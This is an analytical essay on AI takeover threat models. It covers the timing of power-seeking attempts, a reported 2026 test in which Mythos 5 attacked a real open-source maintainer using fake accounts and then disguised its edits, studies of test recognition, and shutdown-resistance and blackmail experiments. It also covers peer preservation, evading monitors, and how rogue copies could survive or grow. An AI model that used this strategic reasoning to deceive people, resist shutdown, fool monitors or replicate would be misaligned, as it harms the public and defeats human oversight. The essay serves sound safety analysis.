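An AI would need all of this knowledge to decide when to act. Let $p_0$ be the chance that an attempt to seize power would succeed now, and $p_1$ the chance that it would succeed later, when the AI was better prepared. Let $r$ be the probability that people replace the AI, or that something else forestalls it, before it gets to make the later attempt. If it waits, its overall chance of success is $(1-r)p_1$, so waiting is better when

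$$(1-r)\,p_1 > p_0.$$

An AI might have a 5% chance of succeeding if it acts now and a 60% chance if it acts later, with a 50% risk of losing its opportunity while it waits. Waiting gives it a 30% chance overall, six times its chance if it acts now, so it should wait unless the risk of losing its opportunity rises above about 92%. Another AI might also have a 5% chance now but only a 10% chance later, with a 60% risk of losing its opportunity. Waiting gives it a 4% chance, so it does slightly better by acting now, even though it has a 95% chance of failing.

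An AI that expects to become much stronger therefore has the best reason to behave well for now. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, acknowledged in its work on sabotage that sophisticated models might commit it only when they were confident of success, and that its methods might not catch this.

Sotala argues that rivals push an AI to act early. In the formula, they do this by increasing $r$. If each of nine rival AIs independently has a 10% chance of moving first and ruining the plan, the chance that at least one does is $1-0.9^9$, or about 61%. An AI that expected a 10% chance of success later would then act now, but one that expected a 60% chance would do better to wait unless it had at least 24 such rivals.

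In a scenario that Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many AIs that aren't yet very capable attack early because of their rivals, and society suffers catastrophic damage before people contain them all. Sotala suggests that an AI in this position might aim only for enough independence to stop a more powerful AI from taking over, rather than for world domination. Early attempts would mostly fail, and each failure would warn people, but they might have little time to respond if several systems acted at once.

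The inequality compares only two options, and cooperating may beat both. Suppose an AI expects cooperation to bring a fraction $c$ of the value of a successful takeover, and a failed takeover to bring nothing. Cooperation is then the best choice when $c$ is larger than both $p_0$ and $(1-r)p_1$. The AI with good prospects would need an offer worth more than 30% of a successful takeover. The AI in a hurry would do better to accept anything above 5%, if it trusted people to keep the bargain. So the pressure that makes an early attack attractive also makes an AI willing to accept less. Unfortunately, a cooperating AI and one waiting to attack might behave identically for a long time.

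There is another reason replacement might not push an AI to hurry. The calculation assumes that an AI loses everything if people replace it, but Carlsmith notes that an AI may also have reason to promote other agents with objectives similar to its own, including slightly modified versions of itself. If it expected its successor to want much the same things, it could wait.

All these results depend on estimates the AI would have to make itself. An AI that thought its chance of success today was 50%, when it was really 5%, would act far too soon. Overestimating the risk of replacement would have the same effect. Poor strategic awareness would therefore make an AI less likely to take over, but could make it more likely to try.

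### The incident of July 2026

The main evidence about how a current AI treats real people who stand between it and a goal comes from a test that went wrong. UK AISI was using capture-the-flag challenges, in which an AI has to find a protected piece of data, the "flag", in a simulated computer network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately given the AI agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Outside people and organisations were not part of the exercise, but nobody had specifically told the agents to leave them alone.

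The institute ran the challenges 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Investigators counted 19 such actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in a single run, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included such actions.

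In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker gets into people's computers by tampering with software they use. It picked a real open-source project, researched its maintainers, and submitted a change containing malicious code. It then created several fake accounts and used them to pressure a maintainer into approving the change. When somebody publicly questioned the change, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent files and messages to real people, some containing harmful code.

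The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But it also said that the agent had nearly succeeded in several cases, and that people's vigilance had prevented it, since no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

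The agents also helped one another without anyone arranging it. One left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used the accounts. An agent could therefore help later ones even after its own run had ended.

UK AISI says the agents did this because they were trying to complete the task. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to solve within the rules. That may have encouraged more extreme methods, but it can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes did the same when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

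### What Mythos 5 understood

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if the institute had invented them for the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether the model had good reason to believe this and whether the belief explained the attack. They recreated the moment just before the model submitted the malicious code, using a simulator in place of the internet so that nothing could reach a real person.

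Agents on long tasks periodically condense their work into a summary and continue from it. The researchers edited this summary, removing misleading words such as "persona" and adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet was real. They let the model carry on in some replays, and in others they stopped and asked it about the situation.

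With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it was carrying on with the task, it kept attacking or preparing to attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly said not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said a real person would be harmed. The sixth, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, didn't attack.

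Carlsmith's definition requires an AI to use what it knows in its plans. Mythos 5 could work out who the maintainer was when asked, but it didn't reliably use that knowledge while trying to get the flag.

When it did give reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, many were bad. It took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although plenty of human programmers keep such files. It argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the route it had found must be part of the exercise. It also treated the date, 2026, as evidence that its surroundings were artificial, although that was the correct year.

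The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable models from the same company did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the errors. Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model tends towards whatever conclusion would let it finish the task acceptably. They suspect that training rewarded this habit, but they lacked the information about the training process needed to confirm it.

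The attack is better evidence of narrow task pursuit than of a bid for power. The agent did use strategy on a small scale. It found out who could approve the code, put social pressure on that person and adapted when it met resistance. But everything it did served the goal of finding the flag, and there is no good evidence that it wanted the accounts for anything else or planned beyond the exercise. An AI with larger ambitions would have had little reason to risk those ambitions for a test score, in an environment that the institute could shut down within the hour.

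The case is still relevant to the total-control requirement, because it shows an AI with fairly ordinary tools choosing on its own to deceive people who were in its way. The narrow interpretation also isn't certain. UK AISI said in its first report that it couldn't tell exactly when the agent understood that its actions were real. The later investigation relied heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not show everything that influenced its behaviour.

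People can also give an AI a false picture of its situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found no others as severe.

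### Whether models recognise tests

To see how common the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, with two to five runs of each challenge per model. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and what reasons it gave when it did not.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
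|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
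| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The rates fell sharply in the Anthropic models after Mythos 5 but rose across the three OpenAI models. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than its predecessors. GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than it looks, since the model stopped mostly because it expected the attack to be difficult.

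The researchers also measured whether the models realised that a simulator was producing the results from their tools. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol said so in 24% of runs and the others in less than 10%. The researchers separately measured whether a model suspected that the exercise was a test of its alignment, meaning whether it would act as its developers intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs while it was working. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time. The question may have prompted the thought, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Mythos 5 could often recognise a test and usually didn't consider whether it was in one.

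High test scores don't by themselves prove that a model can tell tests from reality, because a model that called everything a simulation would score 100%. We also need to know how often it mistakes real work for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that statements voicing this suspicion appeared in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Suppose an AI recognized 89% of tests, wrongly suspected 0.76% of real tasks, and faced one test in every hundred tasks. A task it didn't suspect would then have only about a one in 900 chance of being a test. The two rates come from different settings, so together they may not describe any actual model. But an AI that performed this well could be fairly confident that any single task it didn't suspect was real. It would have less reason for confidence if its plan required it to misbehave in hundreds of them.

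This makes the newer Anthropic models' good results hard to interpret, because those models were also much more likely to identify the exercise as a test of alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute it to better alignment. A model that recognises a test might behave well because the test reminds it of the rules, which would be a weakness but not scheming. It might also be waiting for a better time to act, as in the timing calculation. These results don't show that any model was waiting, but a simulation that the model can recognise is a poor way to rule that out.

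## Protecting itself from shutdown and removal

When an ordinary program misbehaves, people turn it off, as the UK AI Security Institute did with its agents in July 2026. Anyone who thinks an initially ordinary agent could gather power over months or years has to explain why people wouldn't turn it off too. The agent would need a reason to avoid shutdown and a way to keep running after people wanted it gone.

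### The argument that survival is useful

The usual reason for expecting a superintelligence to resist shutdown is that survival helps with almost any other goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals from changing, unless designers explicitly counteracted these "drives". Bostrom (2012) generalized the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* and repeated it in *Superintelligence*. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue things that would help achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Philosophers call these things instrumental goals, and continuing to run is the standard example.

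The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot that aims to deliver coffee and understands that it can't do so once it's switched off has a reason to prevent that, even if it doesn't fear death or value its own existence.

Suppose an agent will complete its task with probability 0.9 if people leave it running, but there is a 0.2 probability that they will shut it down first. Its chance of completing the task is $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$ if it does nothing to prevent shutdown, and 0.9 if it can rule shutdown out. Preventing shutdown is therefore worth 0.18 of the task's value to the agent, whether the task is curing a disease or making paperclips.

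This result assumes that nobody else will do the task. Let $p$ be the agent's chance of success if it keeps running, $s$ the chance of a shutdown, and $r$ the chance that someone else completes the task after a shutdown. Preventing shutdown is then worth

$$s\,(p - r)$$

of the task's value. If a replacement would have an 80% chance of success, the agent gains only 0.02 by preventing its own shutdown. If the replacement would have a 95% chance, the agent should step aside. Companies often retire a model because they have a better one, so an AI that wanted what its developers wanted would often have no reason of this kind to resist. But an AI with a goal its developers didn't share would expect its successor to pursue something else, which makes $r$ close to zero. The argument is therefore strongest for the AIs that people would have most reason to shut down.

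The calculation also assumes that resistance has no drawbacks and always works. Suppose instead that people notice tampering with the off switch with probability $d$ and then always shut the agent down, while unnoticed tampering removes the risk of shutdown. The agent's chance of completing the task is $(1-d)p$ if it tampers and $(1-s)p$ if it doesn't, so tampering improves its chance only when $d$ is smaller than $s$. An agent with a 20% risk of shutdown should leave the switch alone if it has a 30% chance of getting caught. An agent that cares only about the task loses nothing by tampering if it would otherwise certainly be shut down.

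### Whether useful means likely

Most philosophical objections to the argument accept that survival would be useful to an AI but deny that this tells us what the AI would do. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take time he values more than the money and he might well fail. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on what one would have to give up, the risks and the alternatives, as well as how good it would be to have.

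Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that agents usually have more than one goal. He says money would help him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An AI might likewise have a reason to avoid shutdown worth 0.18 of a task, and a much stronger reason not to deceive or injure anyone. Thorstad says the argument for existential risk must show that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, not just that they would find it useful. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends a version of the original argument, concedes that knowing what an agent has an incentive to do isn't enough to predict its behavior without knowing how strong the incentive is.

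Gallow also tests the argument under an assumption that should favour it. He supposes that we know nothing about a superintelligent agent's desires, so we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires, and asks what a perfectly rational agent would then tend to choose. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later, but no general bias towards survival or gathering resources. For example, an agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stockpile advanced technology, because doing so would delay the delivery.

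An agent could be biased towards keeping its options open without being biased towards staying alive, because the world can go on in many ways after a shutdown and the agent might care a great deal about which one occurs. Suppose only one of ten possible outcomes follows from shutdown, and the other nine are open to an agent that keeps running. If each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, it will prefer to keep running nine times out of ten. Those odds depend on treating everything that could happen after a shutdown as a single outcome. If we count those outcomes separately, the odds are no longer nine to one, though the agent still has some reason to keep running because shutdown would take away its ability to choose among them.

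*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the argument. It concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal in a precise sense, but that this may not help much in predicting what an agent will do, because we often can't tell which options would give an agent more power without knowing its final goals. Tarsney thinks prediction becomes easier for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because almost any goal is easier to achieve from that position. The argument is therefore stronger for a superintelligence that could already gain such power than for an agent that starts out ordinary and has to make its early choices while it is weak.

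Gallow's finding about desires may matter more in practice than his finding about survival, because developers retrain models much more often than they destroy them. A change in desires can also be worse than shutdown by an agent's current standards. Tarsney gives the example of an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and faces a change that would make it want as few as possible. After the change, the agent would work against its old goal. An AI that wanted to avoid retraining could give developers no reason to retrain it, which would look exactly like good behaviour.

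Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The obvious account, used in the calculation with 0.9 and 0.2, is that something promotes a goal if it makes success more probable. Sharadin doubts that accounts of this kind can support the dangerous conclusions. This is a real gap in the general thesis, but an AI that in fact chose whatever made success most probable would be just as hard to switch off whether or not the gap was filled.

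### What training adds

Companies don't pick an AI's goals at random, so Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to account for training in a theorem that Thorstad (2026) explains and criticises in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Training rewards an AI for good behaviour in the situations it meets, but many different sets of rewards would have produced the same behaviour in those situations and would favour different behaviour in others. The theorem assumes that the AI is equally likely to have learned any of these sets.

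Suppose the AI meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. If we take any set of rewards that makes shutdown the best choice, and swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the AI could keep returning to, we get an equally likely set under which a sufficiently patient AI would avoid shutdown. We can repeat the swap with every other such state, so if there are enough of them, only a small minority of the sets favour shutdown.

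Thorstad accepts the mathematics but rejects the assumption that all the sets are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal won't steal an albino snake just because they have never seen one. Modern AI models also learn general features of situations and apply what they learn to new situations, so a model that had learned to respect requests to stop would probably respect an unfamiliar request. This is a good reply to the theorem, but it doesn't show that models generalise reliably. Mythos 5, for example, could say that its attack would harm a real person and still carry it out.

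The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain conditions, an agent will reliably prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. One condition is that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Thorstad replies that his dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when he asks. An agent might similarly prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once someone has asked it to.

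A shutdown request can also be evidence that carrying on would be harmful. Suppose it leads the agent to believe that carrying on has a 5% chance of causing harm 20 times as great as the value of its task. The agent would gain 0.9 of the task's value by carrying on, but the expected harm would equal the task's full value, so it should stop. This works only if the agent counts the harm as a loss and trusts the person asking. An agent that cared only about paperclips would take the request as evidence that someone was about to interfere with its paperclips. Thorstad's reply therefore shows that shutdown resistance isn't inevitable, but gives little reason to think that any particular AI has the attitudes that would prevent it.

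Some researchers have tried to remove the incentive to resist shutdown by training agents to be neutral about how long they run. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in which agents collect coins on a small grid and can press a button to make the game last longer. The trained agents collected nearly as many coins as possible in whichever game length they chose, but chose between the lengths at random. This makes an agent easier to stop but less useful. In Thorstad's example, an ordinary agent extends the game to collect both coins, while a neutral one often doesn't, no matter how many extra coins it could collect. Developers who compete to sell capable agents may be reluctant to accept this loss of usefulness.

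### Shutdown experiments

In the best-known experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, had thirteen models solve a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the models received a message that using the command again would run a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

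These rates aren't very surprising, because the models had a task from a user and no particular reason to treat the shutdown as more important. The results with clearer instructions are more informative. When the user's prompt told the models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When the researchers explained that compliance mattered even if it interfered with the current task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% when they told it that the shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

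Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind studied a similar setup in 2025, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter standard, under which a model complied only if it immediately ran the command that would shut it down. They ran each version 1,000 times:

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice appeared | 7% |
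| That a shutdown notice might appear and it should comply | 84% |
| That compliance took priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after its deletion | 100% |

The clear instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and the smaller o4-mini. When the shutdown notice arrived after the models had finished the maths, all three complied every time, without special instructions. Gemini's written reasoning often included concerns about losing its progress, or questions about whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that Gemini was confused about which instruction took priority, and that the experiment gave little evidence of a drive to survive.

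I think they are right about the survival drive, but the argument from instrumental goals doesn't depend on one. An agent that disables a shutdown script to finish its maths problems is behaving as the coffee example predicts. Palisade's researchers also attribute the resistance largely to a drive to complete tasks. The remaining disagreement is about how reassuring it is that a sentence in the prompt can stop the resistance.

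On the optimistic view, if a model resists only because its instructions are unclear, people can learn to use it safely by always telling it that shutdown comes first. The pessimistic reply is that shutdown is one of many obstacles an agent might meet on a long task. Developers can tell the agent in the prompt to allow shutdown, but they can't list everything else it might do to protect its progress. Both views fit the data, which come from one kind of task and from models now more than a year old. Thorstad also points out that no harm would have followed if the models had kept running. The experiments therefore don't show whether a model would resist when people had an urgent reason to stop it.

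A 2025 experiment by Anthropic is harder to explain as confusion about a task. The researchers gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails that implied a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In another version, the researchers gave the models no explicit goal and told them that their replacement shared their goals. Most of the models they tested still resorted to blackmail.

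In that version $r$ should be at least as large as $p$, so a model that believed what it read had no task-based reason to resist. Some models didn't believe it, and reasoned that they couldn't verify the replacement's priorities. Others stated that self-preservation was critical, or assumed that shutting them down would hurt the company because they had served it well. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including the models' doubt that the situation was real. The emails also gave the model an obvious threat to make, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

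Models may also protect one another. Fortune (2026) reported experiments at the University of California on "peer preservation", in which models acted to prevent other models from being shut down. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating the human tendency to protect others or have a general aversion to harming other agents. Whichever explanation is right, this behavior would be a problem for companies that use AI to monitor AI, because the monitor might not report something that would lead to a shutdown.

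### What it takes to keep running

An agent that disables a shutdown script still runs on a computer whose owner can cut the power. To survive people determined to remove it, it would probably need a rogue deployment, meaning copies that run without the knowledge or permission of those responsible for it. In November 2024, METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI for dangerous abilities, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which considers how rogue copies might earn money, obtain hardware and grow in number. Its authors disagreed about how much the threat mattered.

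Unless it steals computing power, a rogue copy has to bring in at least as much money as it costs to run, and more if it is to multiply. Honest work may not bring in enough. The AI that ran a café in Stockholm spent nearly three times what it took in sales. Better agents would do better, but they would have to compete with legitimate agents that could do the same work without the expense of hiding. If that competition pushed the price of AI work down towards the cost of computing, a rogue copy would have little left over for growth. Fraud and theft avoid this problem, but their victims go to the police.

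Hardware would limit where an AI could run copies of itself. In Ord's scenario, the AI hides its copies on insecure computers, but the largest current models don't fit on an ordinary computer and need several specialised servers working together. A smaller model could hide in many more places, but it would be less capable. Servers also need electricity, cooling and repairs, so copies running on them would depend on whoever provided these.

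The main reply to the threat is that rogue copies would hold only a small share of the world's computing power. If they obtained 1% of it and legitimate owners devoted 5% of the rest to finding them, the defenders would be searching with about five times as much computing power as the rogue copies had in total. The defenders could also use police, courts and the cooperation of hardware suppliers, which the rogue copies could not. This is a strong reason to doubt that rogue copies could outgrow everyone else. It is less reassuring if a few copies with a crucial capability could do enormous damage without growing, or if the defenders relied on untrustworthy AIs.

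Rogue copies also become easier to find as they multiply, because each new site uses power, spends money and may leave traces. Suppose the copies earn enough to add 10% to their number every month, after which people find and remove a fraction $h$. The population changes each month by a factor of

$$1.1\,(1-h).$$

If people remove 5% of the AI's copies each month, the population doubles in about 16 months, but if they remove 15%, it halves in about 10 months. At roughly 9%, the population stays the same size. If each copy's monthly chance of being found and removed rises as the population grows, growth will stop when it reaches that level, and the copies will survive in limited numbers without taking over anything.

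Removing every copy of the AI is much harder than limiting their growth. Suppose there are 100 hidden sites and investigators have a 99% chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the probability that they find all 100 is only about 37%. The AI benefits here from the same compounding of small chances that makes recruiting many helpers risky for it. One surviving site could start the process again if it still had money and a working copy. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a clue that exposed one site might expose most of them.

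An AI can survive by hiding, but hiding conflicts with growing quickly. It would no longer need to hide if it became strong enough to survive discovery, as in Karnofsky's idea of a protected "headquarters" that people couldn't easily shut down.

### What METR found in 2025 and 2026

METR judged the danger of rogue replication low when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025. It estimated that the model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 42 minutes. This was a steady improvement on GPT-5, and METR had already found that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create this risk.

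METR's first Frontier Risk Report, covering February and March 2026, was less reassuring. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents at these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. But they couldn't have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

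The agents' uneven abilities help to explain this result. They could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check, but they were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries. Starting a few unauthorised processes is largely a software problem. Keeping them running during an investigation depends on predicting what the investigators will do next, an ability that seems to have developed more slowly than technical skill.

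METR found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions when a task was hard, sometimes egregiously, to complete the task or appear to. This does not show that agents were plotting to survive. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour, which would include the blackmail experiment, but its evidence from real use points to the same motive as the maths experiments, a strong tendency to finish the job.

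METR also tested whether safeguards would catch a misbehaving AI agent. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing that part, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the researcher could plan in private, and monitors that could read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. The most advanced models still had to reason in written language to do hard tasks, and a company can read that reasoning. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to defeat the monitors.

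That protection lasts only as long as models need to write their plans down and companies read them. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months because capabilities were advancing quickly. Models have improved a great deal since March 2026, so the finding that agents could start a small rogue deployment is more likely to still hold than the finding that they couldn't defend one.

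## How ordinary ability could add up to power

A few hidden copies of an AI on rented servers would be a nuisance but hardly a threat to humanity. In Bostrom's story, an AI gets from that position to world domination by becoming vastly more intelligent. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that this may not be necessary, because AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

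### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky sets aside the question of why AIs would want to overthrow humanity. He supposes that, for some strange reason, people keep building AIs that coordinate to do so, and asks whether the AIs would succeed.

Karnofsky starts with an AI that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it, so its developer could use the same hardware to run an enormous number of copies. The copies could earn money from research, software and financial trading, which would pay for more hardware and more copies. They could also find ways to run more copies on each chip. He thinks their numbers could quickly reach billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

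People would do most of this work themselves, because it would be profitable. In his main scenario, companies use AIs throughout the economy, and perhaps let them operate vehicles and weapons. The AIs mostly behave while they wait for an opportunity. He compares them to a population that avoids isolated, doomed attacks and revolts only when it has a real chance of winning.

The AIs would still run on servers that people own. If everyone realised what was happening, they could attack or switch off the few sites that held most of the servers. Karnofsky therefore thinks the AIs would need at least one "headquarters", where they could safely run servers and factories. Human allies could buy or rent it in their own names, in return for money, inventions or a promise of good treatment later. The AIs might instead exploit security holes in a company's systems and fake the records, so that the company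 believed they were working for it. If they already operated military equipment, they might defend territory or make a deal with a government.

Once a headquarters had enough weapons and allies, people might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. It could then expand until the AIs were strong enough to win, with help from AIs elsewhere.

Karnofsky doesn't think people could avoid the danger just by running very few AIs, because that would leave a lot of computing power available to any AI that escaped. It could hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some people to rent more, and grow with little competition. From the outside, this might look like a small firm renting servers for financial trading.

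He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. We would be right to worry about them. But they would have their own land and power stations, and nobody on Earth could shut them down. The attackers in this comparison start with a safe headquarters, which the AIs would find hardest to get.

The AIs' income probably wouldn't grow in proportion to their numbers either. If 300 million copies each earned $100,000 a year, they would earn $30 trillion, roughly the annual output of the United States. Long before they reached that total, they would compete with one another for work and their pay would fall. They could still become rich as a group, but we can't estimate their wealth by multiplying a trader's salary by the number of copies.

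### How many copies there could be

Let $C$ be the computing used to train an AI, $r$ the computing that one copy needs per second, and $T$ the number of seconds in a year, about $3.15 \times 10^7$. The number of copies that the same amount of computing could run for a year is

$$N = \frac{C}{r \times T}.$$

Karnofsky based his inputs on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, a long attempt to estimate how much computing human-level AI would need. He assumed $10^{30}$ operations for training and $10^{14}$ operations per second for each copy. This gives

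$$N = \frac{10^{30}}{10^{14} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}} \approx 320 \text{ million}.$$

That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The formula gives years of work, and the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. If training took 100 days, the same machines could run almost 1.2 billion copies at once for as long as they had electricity.

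Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also predicted that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed (*Machines of Loving Grace*, quoted in *Counting AGIs*, 2024).

The formula gives far fewer copies for an AI that exists. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, the largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, which took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. This is one two-thousandth of the computing Karnofsky assumed. Using his figure for the computing each copy needs, it would be enough to run about 160,000 copies for a year, which is the workforce of a large company. But Epoch AI also found that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would grow 2,000-fold in a little under five years.

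A developer isn't limited to the computing it used for one training run, and companies are now buying huge numbers of chips to run agents for customers. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents could run on the chips that manufacturers could make from 2025 to 2027. They based the number of chips on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits AI chip production. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the result at 33 million to 171 million agents at once, if they use the most capable models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper limit of nearly 2 billion if they use cheap models.

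| Basis of the estimate | Number of copies |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky's inputs | 320 million for a year |
| Grok 4's training, $10^{14}$ operations per second per copy | 160,000 for a year |
| Grok 4's training, $10^{15}$ operations per second per copy | 16,000 for a year |
| AI chips shipped through 2027, most capable models | 33–171 million at once |
| AI chips shipped through 2027, cheap models | Up to nearly 2 billion at once |

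So within a few years, the world could have an AI population close to the size Karnofsky imagined, although delays in building data centres could slow its growth. But no single developer would own all of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If a company with that share used all of it to run agents on its best model, it could run about 3 million to 26 million of them. This would still be an enormous workforce, but the company would have no computing power left for research.

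These numbers depend heavily on how much computing one copy needs. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks AI could already do, but only about 100,000 if each needed $10^{15}$ operations per second, which is roughly Cotra's central estimate for human-level AI. Memory and communication between chips also affect how many agents a data centre can run, and a count of operations leaves them out. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing power grew only 2.6 times.

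Karnofsky also assumes that each copy can replace a skilled remote worker, which is not yet true. In a November 2026 test described in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met the organisation's standard for an employee. The 171 million agents are therefore not equivalent to 171 million people, though they may work much faster and be better at some tasks.

### Whether the copies would work together

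Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it would be easy to run an AI in large numbers. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that a company has a small civilisation's worth of AI minds as soon as it releases a model and runs enough copies to meet demand. They estimate that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any moment in August 2025. Raising and training a person takes decades, but a company can copy a trained AI very quickly. If an AI could take over the world with a million copies, they argue, it wouldn't be long before a million were running. They don't put much weight on the comparison with a civilisation, because they expect a superintelligence to be far more capable than any person.

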